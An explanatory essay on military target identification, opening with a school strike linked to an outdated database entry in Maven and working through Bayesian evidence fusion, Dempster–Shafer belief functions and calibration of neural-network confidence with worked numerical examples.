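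Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may accurately describe the contract, but it doesn't answer the complaint that users thought the check existed. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests such a check was feasible, but not that anyone had asked for it earlier.

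Reports also differ on what the language model inside Maven, Anthropic's Claude, did. Albergotti says it summarised documents, while Military Times says it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. Neither report shows that it chose the school. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images matters little here, because the site was already recorded as military.

### A complete record that was wrong

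Targeting software that held back every site whose military status was less than 95 per cent certain would probably not have held back the school. According to officials cited by The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification remained high through the stages of review. Nobody has published a numerical score for the site, and there may never have been one. But a program that calculated confidence from the main database alone would have had no more evidence against the classification than the reviewers did, because the entry listed a military facility and the analyst's note was in another system.

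Adding reviewers gave less protection than it seemed to, because the intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all began with the same record. They were not independent sources, just as the patrol aircraft was not when it sent the frigate's own label back.

Confidence in a stored record should fall with time unless someone checks the site again. If a share *r* of military sites passes into civilian use each year, a site that was certainly military *n* years ago is still military with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At hypothetical rates of 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent, about 180 and 20 of every 1,000 ten-year-old entries, respectively, would be wrong. An intelligence agency could estimate its own rate by comparing a few hundred randomly chosen old entries with current images.

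The system needs to date each entry by its last observation. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, and if each review had reset the date on the entry, a very old classification would have looked recent. The system also needs to store the observation's source, so that reviewers don't count a label and a set of coordinates from one old assessment as two pieces of evidence.

A limit on the age of data would have worked here even without the analyst's note, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing that the site has changed. Nobody had looked at the site for seven years, so the rule would have held it back until someone did.

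Such a rule would also hold back many genuine targets. Most old naval bases are still naval bases, and a commander who has to approve 1,000 targets in a few days can't order new images of all of them. But fixed sites, unlike the aircraft on the destroyer's radar, can be checked long before a war, and some of the checks take little effort. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare sites automatically with services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. One person familiar with Maven's new function told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The number of valid targets it flags by mistake is not public, and planners would need that figure to know how much work the check creates.

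## Stating confidence as a probability

NATO's standard method for combining identity evidence, STANAG 4162, gives a probability for each identity an object might have. (A STANAG is an agreement by which NATO members adopt a common practice.) Stroscher and Schneider, who had supported the standard's development, describe an experimental version in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*. It ran on simulated and live data in a German air defence control centre. Bodenmüller's system for ships and ground forces uses the same method. NATO has since replaced the 2009 edition, *Identification Data Combining Process*, so some details may have changed. The method is based on Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier example of the aircraft that turned towards the ship and descended.

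### From a report to a probability

The calculation starts with a list of identities. Bodenmüller requires every object to have exactly one of them, so the list contains facts about the object, such as "enemy, military" or "non-aligned, civilian". It leaves out "suspect" and "unknown" because they describe how much the crew knows. The system assigns such labels only at the end. Pietkiewicz (2023), in *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars Using Dezert–Smarandache Theory*, instead puts all six NATO labels on one list as competing hypotheses. This makes the results hard to test, because nobody can check a belief of 0.3 that an aircraft is "suspect" without a way to find out later whether it really was.

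Suppose a ship's ESM receiver declares "radar X" for an aircraft, with the same likelihoods as in the earlier example: 0.9 for radar X, 0.1 for the similar radar Y and 0.01 for neither. The receiver's performance table holds these as P(*D*|*O*), the probability of declaration *D* if the aircraft has property *O*. A second table gives P(*O*|*B*), the probability that an aircraft of identity *B* has property *O*, and depends on what the intelligence staff know about who flies what. The system combines the two tables to get the probability of the declaration for each identity:

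P(*D*|*B*) = Σ P(*D*|*O*) × P(*O*|*B*), summed over every property *O*

With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| | Hostile | Friend | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries radar X | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Carries radar Y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Carries neither | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the report "radar X" | 0.464 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Posterior | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

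For a hostile aircraft, the sum is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.464. The system multiplies this by the prior for "hostile" and does the same for the other identities. It then normalises the three products by dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Further sources contribute further factors. For *n* declarations, the formula is:

P(*B*|*D*₁, …, *D*ₙ) = P(*B*) × P(*D*₁|*B*) × … × P(*D*ₙ|*B*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all identities)

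If the aircraft is also off every published route, and the probability of being off-route is 0.8 for a hostile aircraft, 0.3 for a friend and 0.1 for a neutral, the posterior probability that it is hostile rises from 48 to 76 per cent.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the declarations are conditionally independent, meaning independent given the object's true identity. The formula that combines the two tables similarly assumes that the receiver's report depends only on the radar and not on who is using it. That assumption would fail if hostile crews ran radar X in an unusual mode that the receiver misidentified as radar Y.

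The order of the steps matters when two sources report the same property. If a second receiver with independent errors also reports "radar X", Bodenmüller's system multiplies the two receivers' likelihoods before applying the second table, which gives a posterior of 63 per cent for "hostile". Applying both tables to each report before multiplying would give 88 per cent, which is too high. More receivers can make it nearly certain that the aircraft carries radar X, but they add no information about who owns such radars. In this example, a hostile aircraft is 25 times as likely as a friend to carry one, so the likelihood ratio between "hostile" and "friend" cannot exceed 25, however many receivers report the radar.

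### What an unanswered challenge is worth

The same formula covers the unanswered IFF challenge, whose weight, as the earlier example of jamming showed, depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of the aircraft on an approach are friendly, 10 per cent are hostile, and hostile aircraft never answer the IFF challenge. If friendly aircraft fail to answer 5 per cent of the time, the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is:

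(0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69

If a fault in the ship's own IFF equipment makes friendly aircraft fail 60 per cent of the time, the same silence gives:

(0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.60) = 0.16

The likelihoods should account for how well the sensor is working. A system with one fixed table of likelihoods would count a fault in the ship's sensor as evidence against the aircraft, even though the aircraft has done nothing different. Bodenmüller's system keeps alternative tables for such conditions, such as one for a radar under jamming.

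If the crew think there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault, they should expect friendly aircraft to fail to answer 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 16 per cent of the time, and the silent aircraft is hostile with probability 41 per cent. They can refine this estimate without learning anything more about the silent aircraft, by challenging three others that they already know to be friendly. If none of the three answers, a fault is almost certain and the probability that the silent aircraft is hostile drops to 16 per cent. If all three answer, it rises to 65 per cent.

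It is risky to assume that hostile aircraft never answer an identification query. If a classifier sets the probability of a hostile aircraft answering to exactly zero, it treats a single valid reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly, and no later evidence can change the result, even if the aircraft opens fire. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) avoids this with invented performance tables that give hostile aircraft a 10 per cent chance of producing a positive reply.

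### The case for probability

Armed forces have traditionally written their rules for combining evidence in words. Ralston gives the example of a rule that allows crews to engage an aircraft if either visual observation or non-cooperative target recognition (NCTR) indicates "hostile", provided that neither IFF nor the command network indicates "friend". Ralston's tables show that this rule can allow an attack on one aircraft and forbid an attack on another that is more likely to be hostile. If nine in ten aircraft are friendly, an aircraft that doesn't answer IFF, has no identity on the network, is classed as hostile by NCTR and looks friendly to an observer is hostile with probability 47 per cent. The rule allows an attack on it. If an aircraft gives a positive IFF reply but the other three sources all indicate "hostile", the probability is 69 per cent, yet the rule forbids an attack. The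 people who wrote the rule may have had good reasons to trust IFF more than this, but they could then have included that trust in the tables, where others could check it.

Ralston's four sources can produce 54 combinations of outputs, so there are 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible rules for which combinations count as hostile. Ranking the combinations by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable each is for a hostile aircraft than for a friendly one, leaves only 55 rules worth considering, one for each possible cutoff in the ranking. The best cutoff depends only on the prior and how serious each kind of mistake is. When these change, a commander can move the cutoff without asking engineers to test the sensors again, because the ranking depends only on the sensors.

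Probabilities also keep a system's judgements consistent with one another. Someone who thought an aircraft 60 per cent likely to be hostile and 60 per cent likely not to be would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the aircraft was hostile, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it wasn't, and so would lose 20 cents either way. Philosophers call beliefs that rule out such guaranteed losses coherent, though a coherent system can still be badly wrong.

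Engineers can check a system's calibration by comparing its probabilities with what happens over many tracks, and they can check the performance tables separately. A navy challenges its own side's aircraft every day, so it can measure how often they fail to answer. The figures for hostile aircraft are much harder to measure, because few of these aircraft appear and they aren't available for trials.

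Stroscher and Schneider write that, because the process is mathematically consistent, its posteriors "exactly express the achievable reliability". This is true only if the tables, the priors and the independence assumption are right. *Classification of Uncertainty Sources for Reliable Bayesian Estimation* notes more generally that the uncertainty a Bayesian estimator reports can differ from the actual uncertainty when its assumptions fail. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, shows this in a simulation where a classifier had to tell four targets apart by a feature such as radar frequency. The classifier did well when its assumed distribution of values matched the simulated one, but its accuracy could fall when they differed.

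### Where the numbers come from

Ralston considers accurate performance tables the most critical and probably the most difficult requirement. A sensor's performance varies with range and perhaps with the target's height and the angle from which the sensor sees it, so nobody is likely to measure every case. A panel of experts could supply provisional figures. Stroscher and Schneider found that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, and that engineers could tune the system only through intensive testing. Krüger and Ziegler's *User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration* (2008) treats setting up the process as a separate problem.

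The prior is even harder to estimate, because it describes what is flying near the ship today. Ralston expects intelligence staff to estimate it before operations begin. In his example, all four sources indicating "hostile" is 270 times as probable for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one. If nine in ten aircraft nearby are friendly, the posterior probability that this one is hostile is 97 per cent. After several days of a successful air campaign, 99 in 100 might be friendly, which would lower the posterior to 73 per cent. With the costs Ralston assumes, no combination of outputs would then justify the label "hostile".

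Stroscher and Schneider also studied how much imprecise priors and tables affect the result, and call the answer satisfactory as long as the sensors are known and contribute at least some evidence. They give no figures, so it isn't clear how large an error they tried. Their finding is compatible with Ralston's, because strong evidence can outweigh a small error in the prior but not always a tenfold one.

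The prior also depends on which aircraft the staff count. They could count everything that flew in the region last month, or only aircraft that have not reported themselves by PPLI. The second group contains a larger share of hostile aircraft because most friendly aircraft report by PPLI and are therefore excluded. If staff use that share as the prior, the system should not also treat the missing PPLI as evidence, because that would count it twice.

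A prior can also enter the calculation unnoticed. Bodenmüller's system uses the probabilities from its image-recognition software directly as likelihoods. Suppose 80 per cent of the images used to train such software showed fighters, and it returns "fighter, 0.8" for a picture too blurred to reveal anything. That output only reflects the share of fighters in the training data, but if 10 per cent of the aircraft in the area are fighters, the fusion system would raise the probability of "fighter" from 10 to 31 per cent. Engineers can prevent this by dividing the software's probability for each class by that class's share of the training images, a correction that Bodenmüller does not mention.

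Bayesians often respond to doubts about the prior by calculating with a range of priors. In the example where friendly aircraft fail to answer 5 per cent of the time, priors for "hostile" from 2 to 20 per cent give posteriors from 29 to 83 per cent. A crew that sees this range knows that the result depends heavily on the assumed prior. If the ship then gets evidence that is 50 times as probable for a hostile aircraft, the range narrows to between 95 and 99.6 per cent, and the choice of prior hardly matters. Someone still has to choose the range of priors, because allowing every prior from 0 to 100 per cent would give posteriors from 0 to 100 per cent, whatever the sensor data.

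### Sources that fail together

With Ralston's tables, an aircraft can become suspect even if no source has identified it. If it doesn't answer IFF, has no identity on the network, and neither an observer nor NCTR can identify it, the probability that it is hostile rises from 10 to 45 per cent. This calculation treats these four results as independent, which they may not be. An electrical failure could stop a friendly aircraft from both answering IFF and reporting itself on the network. If half the friendly aircraft that fail to answer IFF are also unidentified on the network, instead of the quarter that the tables imply, the probability is 29 per cent.

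Ralston acknowledges that a command network may pass on earlier identifications from similar sensors. He assumes negligible correlation to keep the examples simple and lists partial correlation as a subject for further research. The 2009 edition of the NATO standard has a chapter on combining dependent sources.

Dependence also affects repeated observations by one sensor. Peri describes the usual procedure, in which the posterior after one observation becomes the prior for the next. When friendly aircraft fail to answer 5 per cent of the time, one unanswered challenge makes the probability of "hostile" 69 per cent, and a second would raise it to 98 per cent. That is correct if the failures are independent, as with random bursts of interference. If the usual cause is a broken transponder, a friendly aircraft that fails to answer once will fail again, and the probability should stay at 69 per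 cent however many times the ship repeats the challenge.

The Bayesian remedy is to add the common cause to the model. The calculation with the 20 per cent chance of faulty IFF equipment did this for one cause. A Bayesian network does it for many by recording which variables influence which, but each link requires another probability, and designers can include only the causes they have thought of.

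### How much evidence lies behind the number

Krüger and Kratzke (2009) point out in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification* that users need to know how far they can rely on an identity the process gives them. A posterior probability of 69 per cent does not show whether the 5 per cent failure rate used to calculate it came from one failure in 20 challenges or 100 in 2,000.

A Bayesian can show the difference with a probability distribution over the failure rate. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible before the trials, one failure in 20 implies a 95 per cent probability that the rate is between about 1 and 24 per cent. The corresponding range for the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is 32 to 90 per cent. After 100 failures in 2,000, that range narrows to 65 to 73 per cent.

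Averaging over the distribution also lowers the probability that the silent aircraft is hostile, from 69 per cent to 55, because the average failure rate after one failure in 20 is 9 per cent, not 5. A crew that has to act at once should use the average. The width of the range still shows how much the probability might change with more data.

A single probability can also hide contradictory reports. If one report is nine times as probable for a hostile aircraft as for a friend, and another is nine times as probable for a friend, they cancel out and the posterior equals the prior. Bodenmüller's system therefore compares the sources in pairs before combining them. It alerts the operator if one source makes an identity very likely and another makes it very unlikely, or if they strongly favour different identities. It also checks the combined evidence against the prior.

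Some critics think that a probability distribution still overstates what is known when there is hardly any evidence. Peri describes evidence that points to a set of aircraft types without favouring any of them. The Bayesian representation spreads the weight evenly over the set, while belief functions assign it to the set as a whole. The distribution over the failure rate has a similar weakness, because treating every rate as equally plausible was itself a choice of prior. After 2,000 challenges that choice makes almost no difference, but after 20 it alone raises the estimated failure rate from 5 to 9 per cent.

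## Keeping ignorance apart from evenly balanced evidence

Suppose a patrol ship's display shows two boats, one to the north and one to the south, each with a 50 per cent probability of being hostile. Nobody has examined the northern boat, so it still has the 50 per cent that the system assigns to every new track. The crew has strong evidence on the southern boat, but an intercepted signal points to an enemy missile boat and a photograph points to a fishing boat.

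Almost any new observation would help with the northern boat. For the southern boat, the crew should find out why the reports conflict before collecting more. A Bayesian system can show the difference between missing and conflicting evidence with additions such as Bodenmüller's alert for contradictory sources. Belief functions represent that difference in the numbers themselves. Engineers usually call this approach Dempster–Shafer theory, after A. P. Dempster, who laid the groundwork in 1967, and Glenn Shafer, who turned it into a general theory in 1976.

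### Weight on sets of identities

The method starts from a list of mutually exclusive identities. Each source has a total weight of 1, which can go to sets of identities as well as to single ones. Weight on "hostile or neutral" supports the pair without being split between the two. Weight on the whole list favours no identity, so it measures how much the source leaves undecided.

Suppose an intercepted signal puts 0.5 on "hostile", 0.3 on "hostile or neutral" and 0.2 on the whole list of hostile, neutral and friend. The belief in an identity is the weight that supports it and nothing else. Its plausibility is all the weight compatible with it:

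| Identity | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.5 |
| Friend | 0 | 0.2 |

The plausibility of an identity equals 1 minus the belief that the target is something else. Here 0.8 of the weight rules out "friend", so its plausibility is 0.2. In *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion*, a technical note for Australia's defence department, El-Mahassni and White (2015) write that users may read belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability. They add that some statisticians still dispute what the weights mean.

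Total ignorance, as with the northern boat, means putting the whole weight of 1 on the full list, so every identity has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A Bayesian system that spreads its prior evenly has to give each identity a single probability, which depends on how engineers wrote the list. "Hostile" gets 50 per cent if the only alternative is "not hostile", but 33 per cent if the alternatives are "neutral" and "friend".

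Evidence in identification can point to a set of platforms because, as Peri notes, several may carry the same type of radar. Suppose an ESM receiver assigns a weight of 0.7 to a radar that both corvettes and coastguard cutters carry, and 0.3 to one that only cutters carry. The weights on the ships are then 0.7 for "corvette or cutter" and 0.3 for "cutter". The Bayesian method would also require an estimate of how common each radar is on each kind of ship, which intelligence staff may have no good way to make.

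### Combining two sources

Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other, and gives the product to whatever identities the two sets share. For example, "hostile or neutral" and "hostile or friend" share only "hostile". If two sets share nothing, their product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining weights until they total 1:

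*m*₁₂(*C*) = Σ *m*₁(*A*) × *m*₂(*B*) ÷ (1 − κ), summed over all pairs *A*, *B* whose common part is *C*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the weights from the two sources, and κ is the total conflict.

Suppose the signal from the southern boat puts 0.9 on "hostile" and the photograph puts 0.9 on "harmless", each leaving 0.1 uncommitted. Multiplying these values gives 0.09 for "hostile", 0.09 for "harmless", 0.01 uncommitted and 0.81 in conflict. After scaling, "hostile" has a belief of 0.47 and a plausibility of 0.53. For the northern boat, these figures are 0 and 1, so the display can now show the two boats differently.

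After scaling, however, the result no longer shows the conflict of 0.81. The transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets first published in 1990, multiplies the weights in the same way but keeps the conflict as weight on the empty set. The empty set stands for "none of the listed identities".

Under either rule, combining total ignorance with a report leaves the report unchanged, so a system can start without a prior. But if the crew knows that 5 per cent of boats in the area are hostile, leaving that out discards evidence. The signal alone gives a belief of 0.9 that the boat is hostile. If the system enters the 5 per cent as another source, Dempster's rule gives 34 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure for a signal that is ten times as probable for a hostile boat as for a harmless one. So even for the northern boat, total ignorance is the right description only if the crew has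 no idea what proportion of boats in the area are hostile.

### The two doctors

Farrell argues for the transferable belief model with an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. A patient with headaches sees two doctors. One gives a 99 per cent chance of migraine and 1 per cent of stroke. The other gives a 99 per cent chance of allergies and 1 per cent of stroke. Stroke is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so it gets a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the rest is conflict. Dempster's rule scales this weight up to 1 and returns stroke with certainty, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The transferable belief model leaves stroke at 0.01 per cent and assigns the other 99.99 per cent to a diagnosis neither doctor named.

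Bayesians reply that the zeros cause this result. The doctor who favoured migraine gave allergies a probability of zero, and no support from the other doctor can raise it. Suppose the doctors instead give migraine, stroke and allergies probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). If the three were equally probable beforehand, multiplying and normalising gives about 0.5 per cent for stroke and 49.7 per cent for each of the others.

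Dempster's rule also gives a sensible result without the zeros. If each doctor puts 0.98 on the favoured diagnosis and 0.01 on stroke, and leaves 0.01 uncommitted, the combined belief in stroke is 1.5 per cent. El-Mahassni and White recommend leaving some weight uncommitted for this reason, and compare this to the Bayesian practice of avoiding likelihoods of zero. The example is therefore a stronger argument against assigning zeros carelessly than against either theory.

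The Bayesian answer still doesn't show that the doctors contradict each other. If both doctors had been torn between migraine and allergies, the probabilities could have been nearly the same. A low total before normalising is a sign of conflict. Here the products add up to only 0.02, compared with 0.96 if both doctors had strongly favoured migraine. A system has to keep that total, or the warning is lost, as it is in Dempster's rule.

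### What the conflict means

Farrell reads the 99.99 per cent as support for an illness that neither doctor considered. That follows only if both doctors are reliable, which is the assumption behind multiplying their weights and keeping what they have in common. But one doctor may be wrong. When at least one source is reliable, Farrell uses a disjunctive, or "either-or", rule, which gives each product to the union of the two sets instead of their common part. Here it puts 98 per cent on "migraine or allergies", which many people would find a more natural conclusion than an unknown illness.

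A ship's crew faces the same choice when a signal and a photograph disagree. The weight on the empty set is the same whether the boat's type is missing from the list, one source has failed, or the reports concern two different boats. It therefore gives the crew a reason to investigate but doesn't show which of these is the cause.

Conflict can also build up between sources that agree. Suppose ten sensors each put 0.9 on "hostile" and 0.1 on "friend". The transferable belief model then puts 65 per cent of the weight on "none of the listed identities", because it counts every pairing of one sensor's 0.9 with another's 0.1 as conflict. If each sensor left the 0.1 uncommitted instead, there would be no conflict. Engineers have to decide whether a sensor's remaining weight represents evidence for another identity or a lack of evidence. Otherwise, a display that warned of conflict would raise many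 false alarms.

### Two tracks that cross

Farrell uses the either-or rule when tracks come so close together that the system can no longer tell them apart. Suppose track A has a weight of 0.9 on "missile boat" and 0.1 on "fishing boat", and track B has the reverse. The boats pass close to each other, then separate, and nobody knows which is which.

Farrell describes two older ways of handling this. A system can label both tracks "unknown", which discards everything the crew had learned, or leave both labels unchanged, which has an even chance of attaching each label to the wrong boat. The either-or rule gives both tracks the same new weights:

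| | Missile boat | Fishing boat | One or the other | None of the listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track A before | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Track B before | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Each track after crossing | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Track B after new evidence | 0.091 | 0.819 | 0 | 0.09 |

The 0.82 is the sum of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, the two products that pair one type with the other. For each track, most of the weight is now assigned to "missile boat or fishing boat", without favoring either. The system still rules out a tanker for both tracks.

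In the last row, a sensor observes track B after the crossing and assigns 0.1 to "missile boat" and 0.9 to "fishing boat". Farrell combines this with the earlier weights using the transferable belief model's ordinary rule. Once the 0.09 in conflict is set aside, "fishing boat" is back at 90 per cent. That figure comes entirely from the new observation, because the old evidence no longer favours either type. A Bayesian who gave track B even odds after the crossing would also reach 90 per cent. In this example, belief functions describe the state between the crossing and the new observation more fully, but they don't produce a better identification afterwards.

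The new observation should also change the estimate for track A, because if track B is the fishing boat, track A is probably the missile boat. Farrell calls this a powerful deduction that a system could make for the crew, but his worked example updates only track B. A Bayesian calculation that considers both boats together, with an even chance that the tracks swapped, raises the probability that track A is the missile boat from 50 to 76 per cent. A system that stores separate weights for each track would miss this, because the weights don't record that the two identities depend on each other.

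To apply the either-or rule, a system must detect when two tracks have become confused. Farrell compares their positions and velocities, measuring the gap relative to the uncertainty in both. The system treats the tracks as indistinguishable when the gap falls below a threshold (10.6 on his scale) and separates them again only when it exceeds a higher threshold (12.6). With a single threshold, the system could switch repeatedly between labelling two boats sailing side by side "confused" and "distinct".

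Late evidence about one boat can change the estimated identity of another. In another of Farrell's examples, an image of the boat on track A arrives only after tracks A and B have become confused. Repeating the either-or calculation with the image included also changes the weights for track B, because the image may now describe the boat on either track.

### Reporting a coarser label

After the crossing, a system could report "missile boat or fishing boat". For longer lists, Farrell finds a suitable broader label by moving up a tree of categories. To do this he needs ordinary probabilities, which he gets by dividing the weight on each set equally among its members and removing any weight on the empty set. Smets called the result the pignistic probability, from the Latin word for a stake in a bet.

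Farrell's method starts with the probabilities for the most specific types. It then moves up one level, spreads each category's probability evenly over the types inside it, and measures how much information is lost relative to the original probabilities. If the loss stays below a set limit, the system may report the broader categories. The method keeps moving up until the next step would exceed the limit.

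Farrell tried this with real evidence about maximum speed, maximum altitude and a friend-or-foe declaration, using a tree of 754 specific types. The evidence left 19 candidates. One level up, two categories covered them with no loss, so the system could report two labels instead of 19. At the next level, a single category covered them all, but the loss exceeded the limit of 0.05 and the process stopped. The article gives this loss as 0.4, although its own formula gives about 0.67, which is also over the limit.

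Farrell's numbers imply that the single category contained about 57 types and that the 19 candidates were equally probable. Reporting the category would have brought back about 38 types that the evidence had excluded, which is two-thirds of the category, hence the figure of 0.67. A limit of 0.05 is therefore strict, because when the candidates are equally probable, it allows the evidence to have ruled out at most one in 20 of the types under the broader label.

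A coarser label is often a useful partial answer, but Farrell's measure counts types and doesn't reflect what the crew will do with the label. In the crossing example, the category above "missile boat" and "fishing boat" might be "surface vessel", which is true but omits the only distinction that matters. Moving up from "F-16 or F-18" to "fighter" matters far less, even if the formula gives the same loss. Designers could prevent the system from merging military with civilian types, or show a warning when it does.

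### Tests against Bayesian classifiers

Peri also tested a belief-function classifier in the four-target simulation that showed how wrong assumptions can hurt a Bayesian classifier. Each target had two equally likely modes of operation, and the feature's values overlapped between targets. The values were either spread evenly over a range or clustered around its middle, and the classifier assumed one pattern or the other, so its assumption was right in two of the four cases and wrong in the other two.

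After five observations, the Bayesian classifier identified the correct target 70 per cent of the time on average over the four cases, and the belief-function classifier 58 per cent. The Bayesian classifier was generally better, except in the case where the values were spread evenly but the classifier expected clusters. The belief-function classifier's accuracy varied less across the cases, with a spread of 19 percentage points compared with 36.

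Peri then changed how the belief-function classifier assigned its weights and reported two of the cases again. The classifiers now did equally well on average when the assumption was right, and the belief-function classifier did slightly better when it was wrong. The original Bayesian advantage therefore depended a good deal on one choice of weights, and Peri lists the best way to calculate them as an open question.

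The simulation also left out the situations for which people recommend belief functions. Every target was on the classifier's list, all the evidence was of one kind, and the score counted only whether the classifier named the right target. A method that returned "target 2 or target 3" when the evidence fitted both would have scored no better for doing so. Peri calls the data simplistic and says testing needs realistic emissions.

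Peri cites a Dempster–Shafer identification system that the Canadian Navy has used, CANEWS 2, which analyses intercepted radar signals. This shows that the calculations are practical on a ship, but Peri gives no accuracy figures for the system, and Farrell's article gives none for the transferable belief model. The evidence that these methods identify targets better than a well-built Bayesian system is therefore weak, and the case for them rests mainly on their ability to distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence.

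### Computing cost and the choice of rule

A list of *n* identities can form 2ⁿ sets, so the calculation can grow quickly. El-Mahassni and White combine three allegiances with five platform types to get 15 identities, which form 32,768 sets. Removing seven combinations known to be impossible leaves 256 sets. They warn that keeping the full list may still be better, in case later evidence concerns one of the removed combinations.

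With 754 types there are about 10²²⁷ sets, far too many to store. Farrell avoids this by representing each category as a string of 754 ones and zeros, with a one for every type it contains, so a computer can find the common part of two categories by comparing their strings. The tree also helps, because any two of its categories are either separate or nested, so combining them by their common part never creates a set outside the tree. The either-or rule can create new sets, however, and a crowded sea with many crossings would produce more of them.

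Choosing a rule for combining reports is harder, because rules can disagree about the most likely identity. El-Mahassni and White apply five rules to five small sets of invented sensor reports. In one set, the first sensor assigns 0.7 to a friendly aircraft of type A and 0.1 to a neutral one. The second assigns 0.6 to the friendly aircraft and 0 to the neutral one, but the third assigns 0.6 to the neutral one and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 to the friendly aircraft, and it gives 0 to the neutral one because the second sensor did.

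Yager's rule, which moves conflict to the whole list instead of discarding it, gives 0.17 to the friendly aircraft, 0.32 to the neutral one and 0.49 to the whole list. The result depends on the order of the reports, although it looks more cautious. If the system combines the second and third reports before adding the first, the friendly aircraft gets 0.59 and the neutral one 0.06. On a network where reports arrive at unpredictable times, two ships could identify the same aircraft differently from the same evidence. Dempster's rule and the transferable belief model give the same result in any order.

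El-Mahassni and White invented the reports without specifying a true identity, so their comparison can't show which rule is right. It does show that engineers need a reason to choose a rule beyond its output looking sensible, such as how reliable they think the sources are.

### Back to one number

Someone eventually has to act, and most ways of comparing costs and risks need ordinary probabilities. El-Mahassni and White compare four ways of converting weights into probabilities. They apply them to one set of results in which most of the weight rests on pairs of identities, while "hostile, type B" is the only single identity with any weight of its own, 0.08:

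| Conversion | Friendly A | Hostile B | Neutral A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate uncertainty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plausibility | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Pignistic | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Generalised pignistic | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The generalised pignistic conversion divides each set's weight in proportion to the weight its members already have on their own. Only "hostile B" has any, so it receives nearly all the weight of every set that contains it. The aggregate uncertainty conversion keeps the probabilities as even as the weights allow. If the system acted on any identity above 50 per cent, three of the conversions would yield no decision and the fourth would declare the same aircraft hostile.

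The transferable belief model is attractive because it can warn that the true identity may not be on the list, but the pignistic conversion also removes that warning. El-Mahassni and White point out that the conversion divides the probability among the listed identities as though the list were complete, even though the model allows for others. In the example of the two doctors, the conversion removes the 99.99 per cent on the empty set and scales stroke back up to 100 per cent, the answer Farrell set out to avoid.

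The patrol ship has the same problem, because the pignistic conversion gives both boats a 50 per cent probability of being hostile, the same as at the start. The crew can see that one boat is unexamined and the other has contradictory reports only if the display shows the uncommitted weight and the conflict beside the probability. If software acts on the identity without a person, its designers have to write rules that use those two figures before the conversion removes them.

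## What the confidence of a learned classifier is worth

Suppose image-recognition software on the patrol ship labels one of the boats "missile boat, 94 per cent". The software was given no prior or table of likelihoods, although the figure looks like a posterior. It is a neural network, a program that turns an image into a label using millions of adjustable weights. Engineers collect labelled examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until most of the network's answers match the labels. Whether labels given at 94 per cent are right 94 times in 100 depends on how closely the boat, the light and the camera resemble those in the examples.

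In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. According to Military Times, an Air Force general told Defense One that the program was "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That may well be the cause, but it doesn't explain why the confidence stayed at 90 per cent.

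### From scores to percentages

A typical network first calculates a score for each class it knows, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(*s*) over all classes)

If an aircraft scores 4 for "fighter", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "helicopter", the exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. The formula divides each exponential by their total, which gives 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent, so the percentages always add up to 100.

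Only the differences between the scores affect the result. A type of drone that was not in the training data might score −6, −9 and −10, far below the scores of any fighter in the examples, and the percentages would again be 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7. The division removes any sign the low scores might have given that the drone was unfamiliar, so Farrell's objection to closed lists applies here too.

Strange inputs can even raise the confidence. The scores are roughly weighted sums of features the network extracts from the image or echo. If an unusually strong echo doubles every feature, the scores roughly double to 8, 2 and 0, and the confidence in "fighter" rises to 99.7 per cent.

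A missing sensor causes similar trouble. When a camera fails, engineers often fill its input with zeros, and the network calculates scores from the zeros as it would from a picture. If both radar and camera worked in every training example, the network had no examples from which to learn to lower its confidence when the image is blank.

### Correcting the percentages

The simplest remedy is recalibration. In the most common version, temperature scaling, engineers divide all the scores by one number before applying softmax. Dividing by 2, for example, can turn a confidence of 93.6 per cent into one of 73.6 per cent. They choose the number that calibrates the network on labelled cases held out of training.

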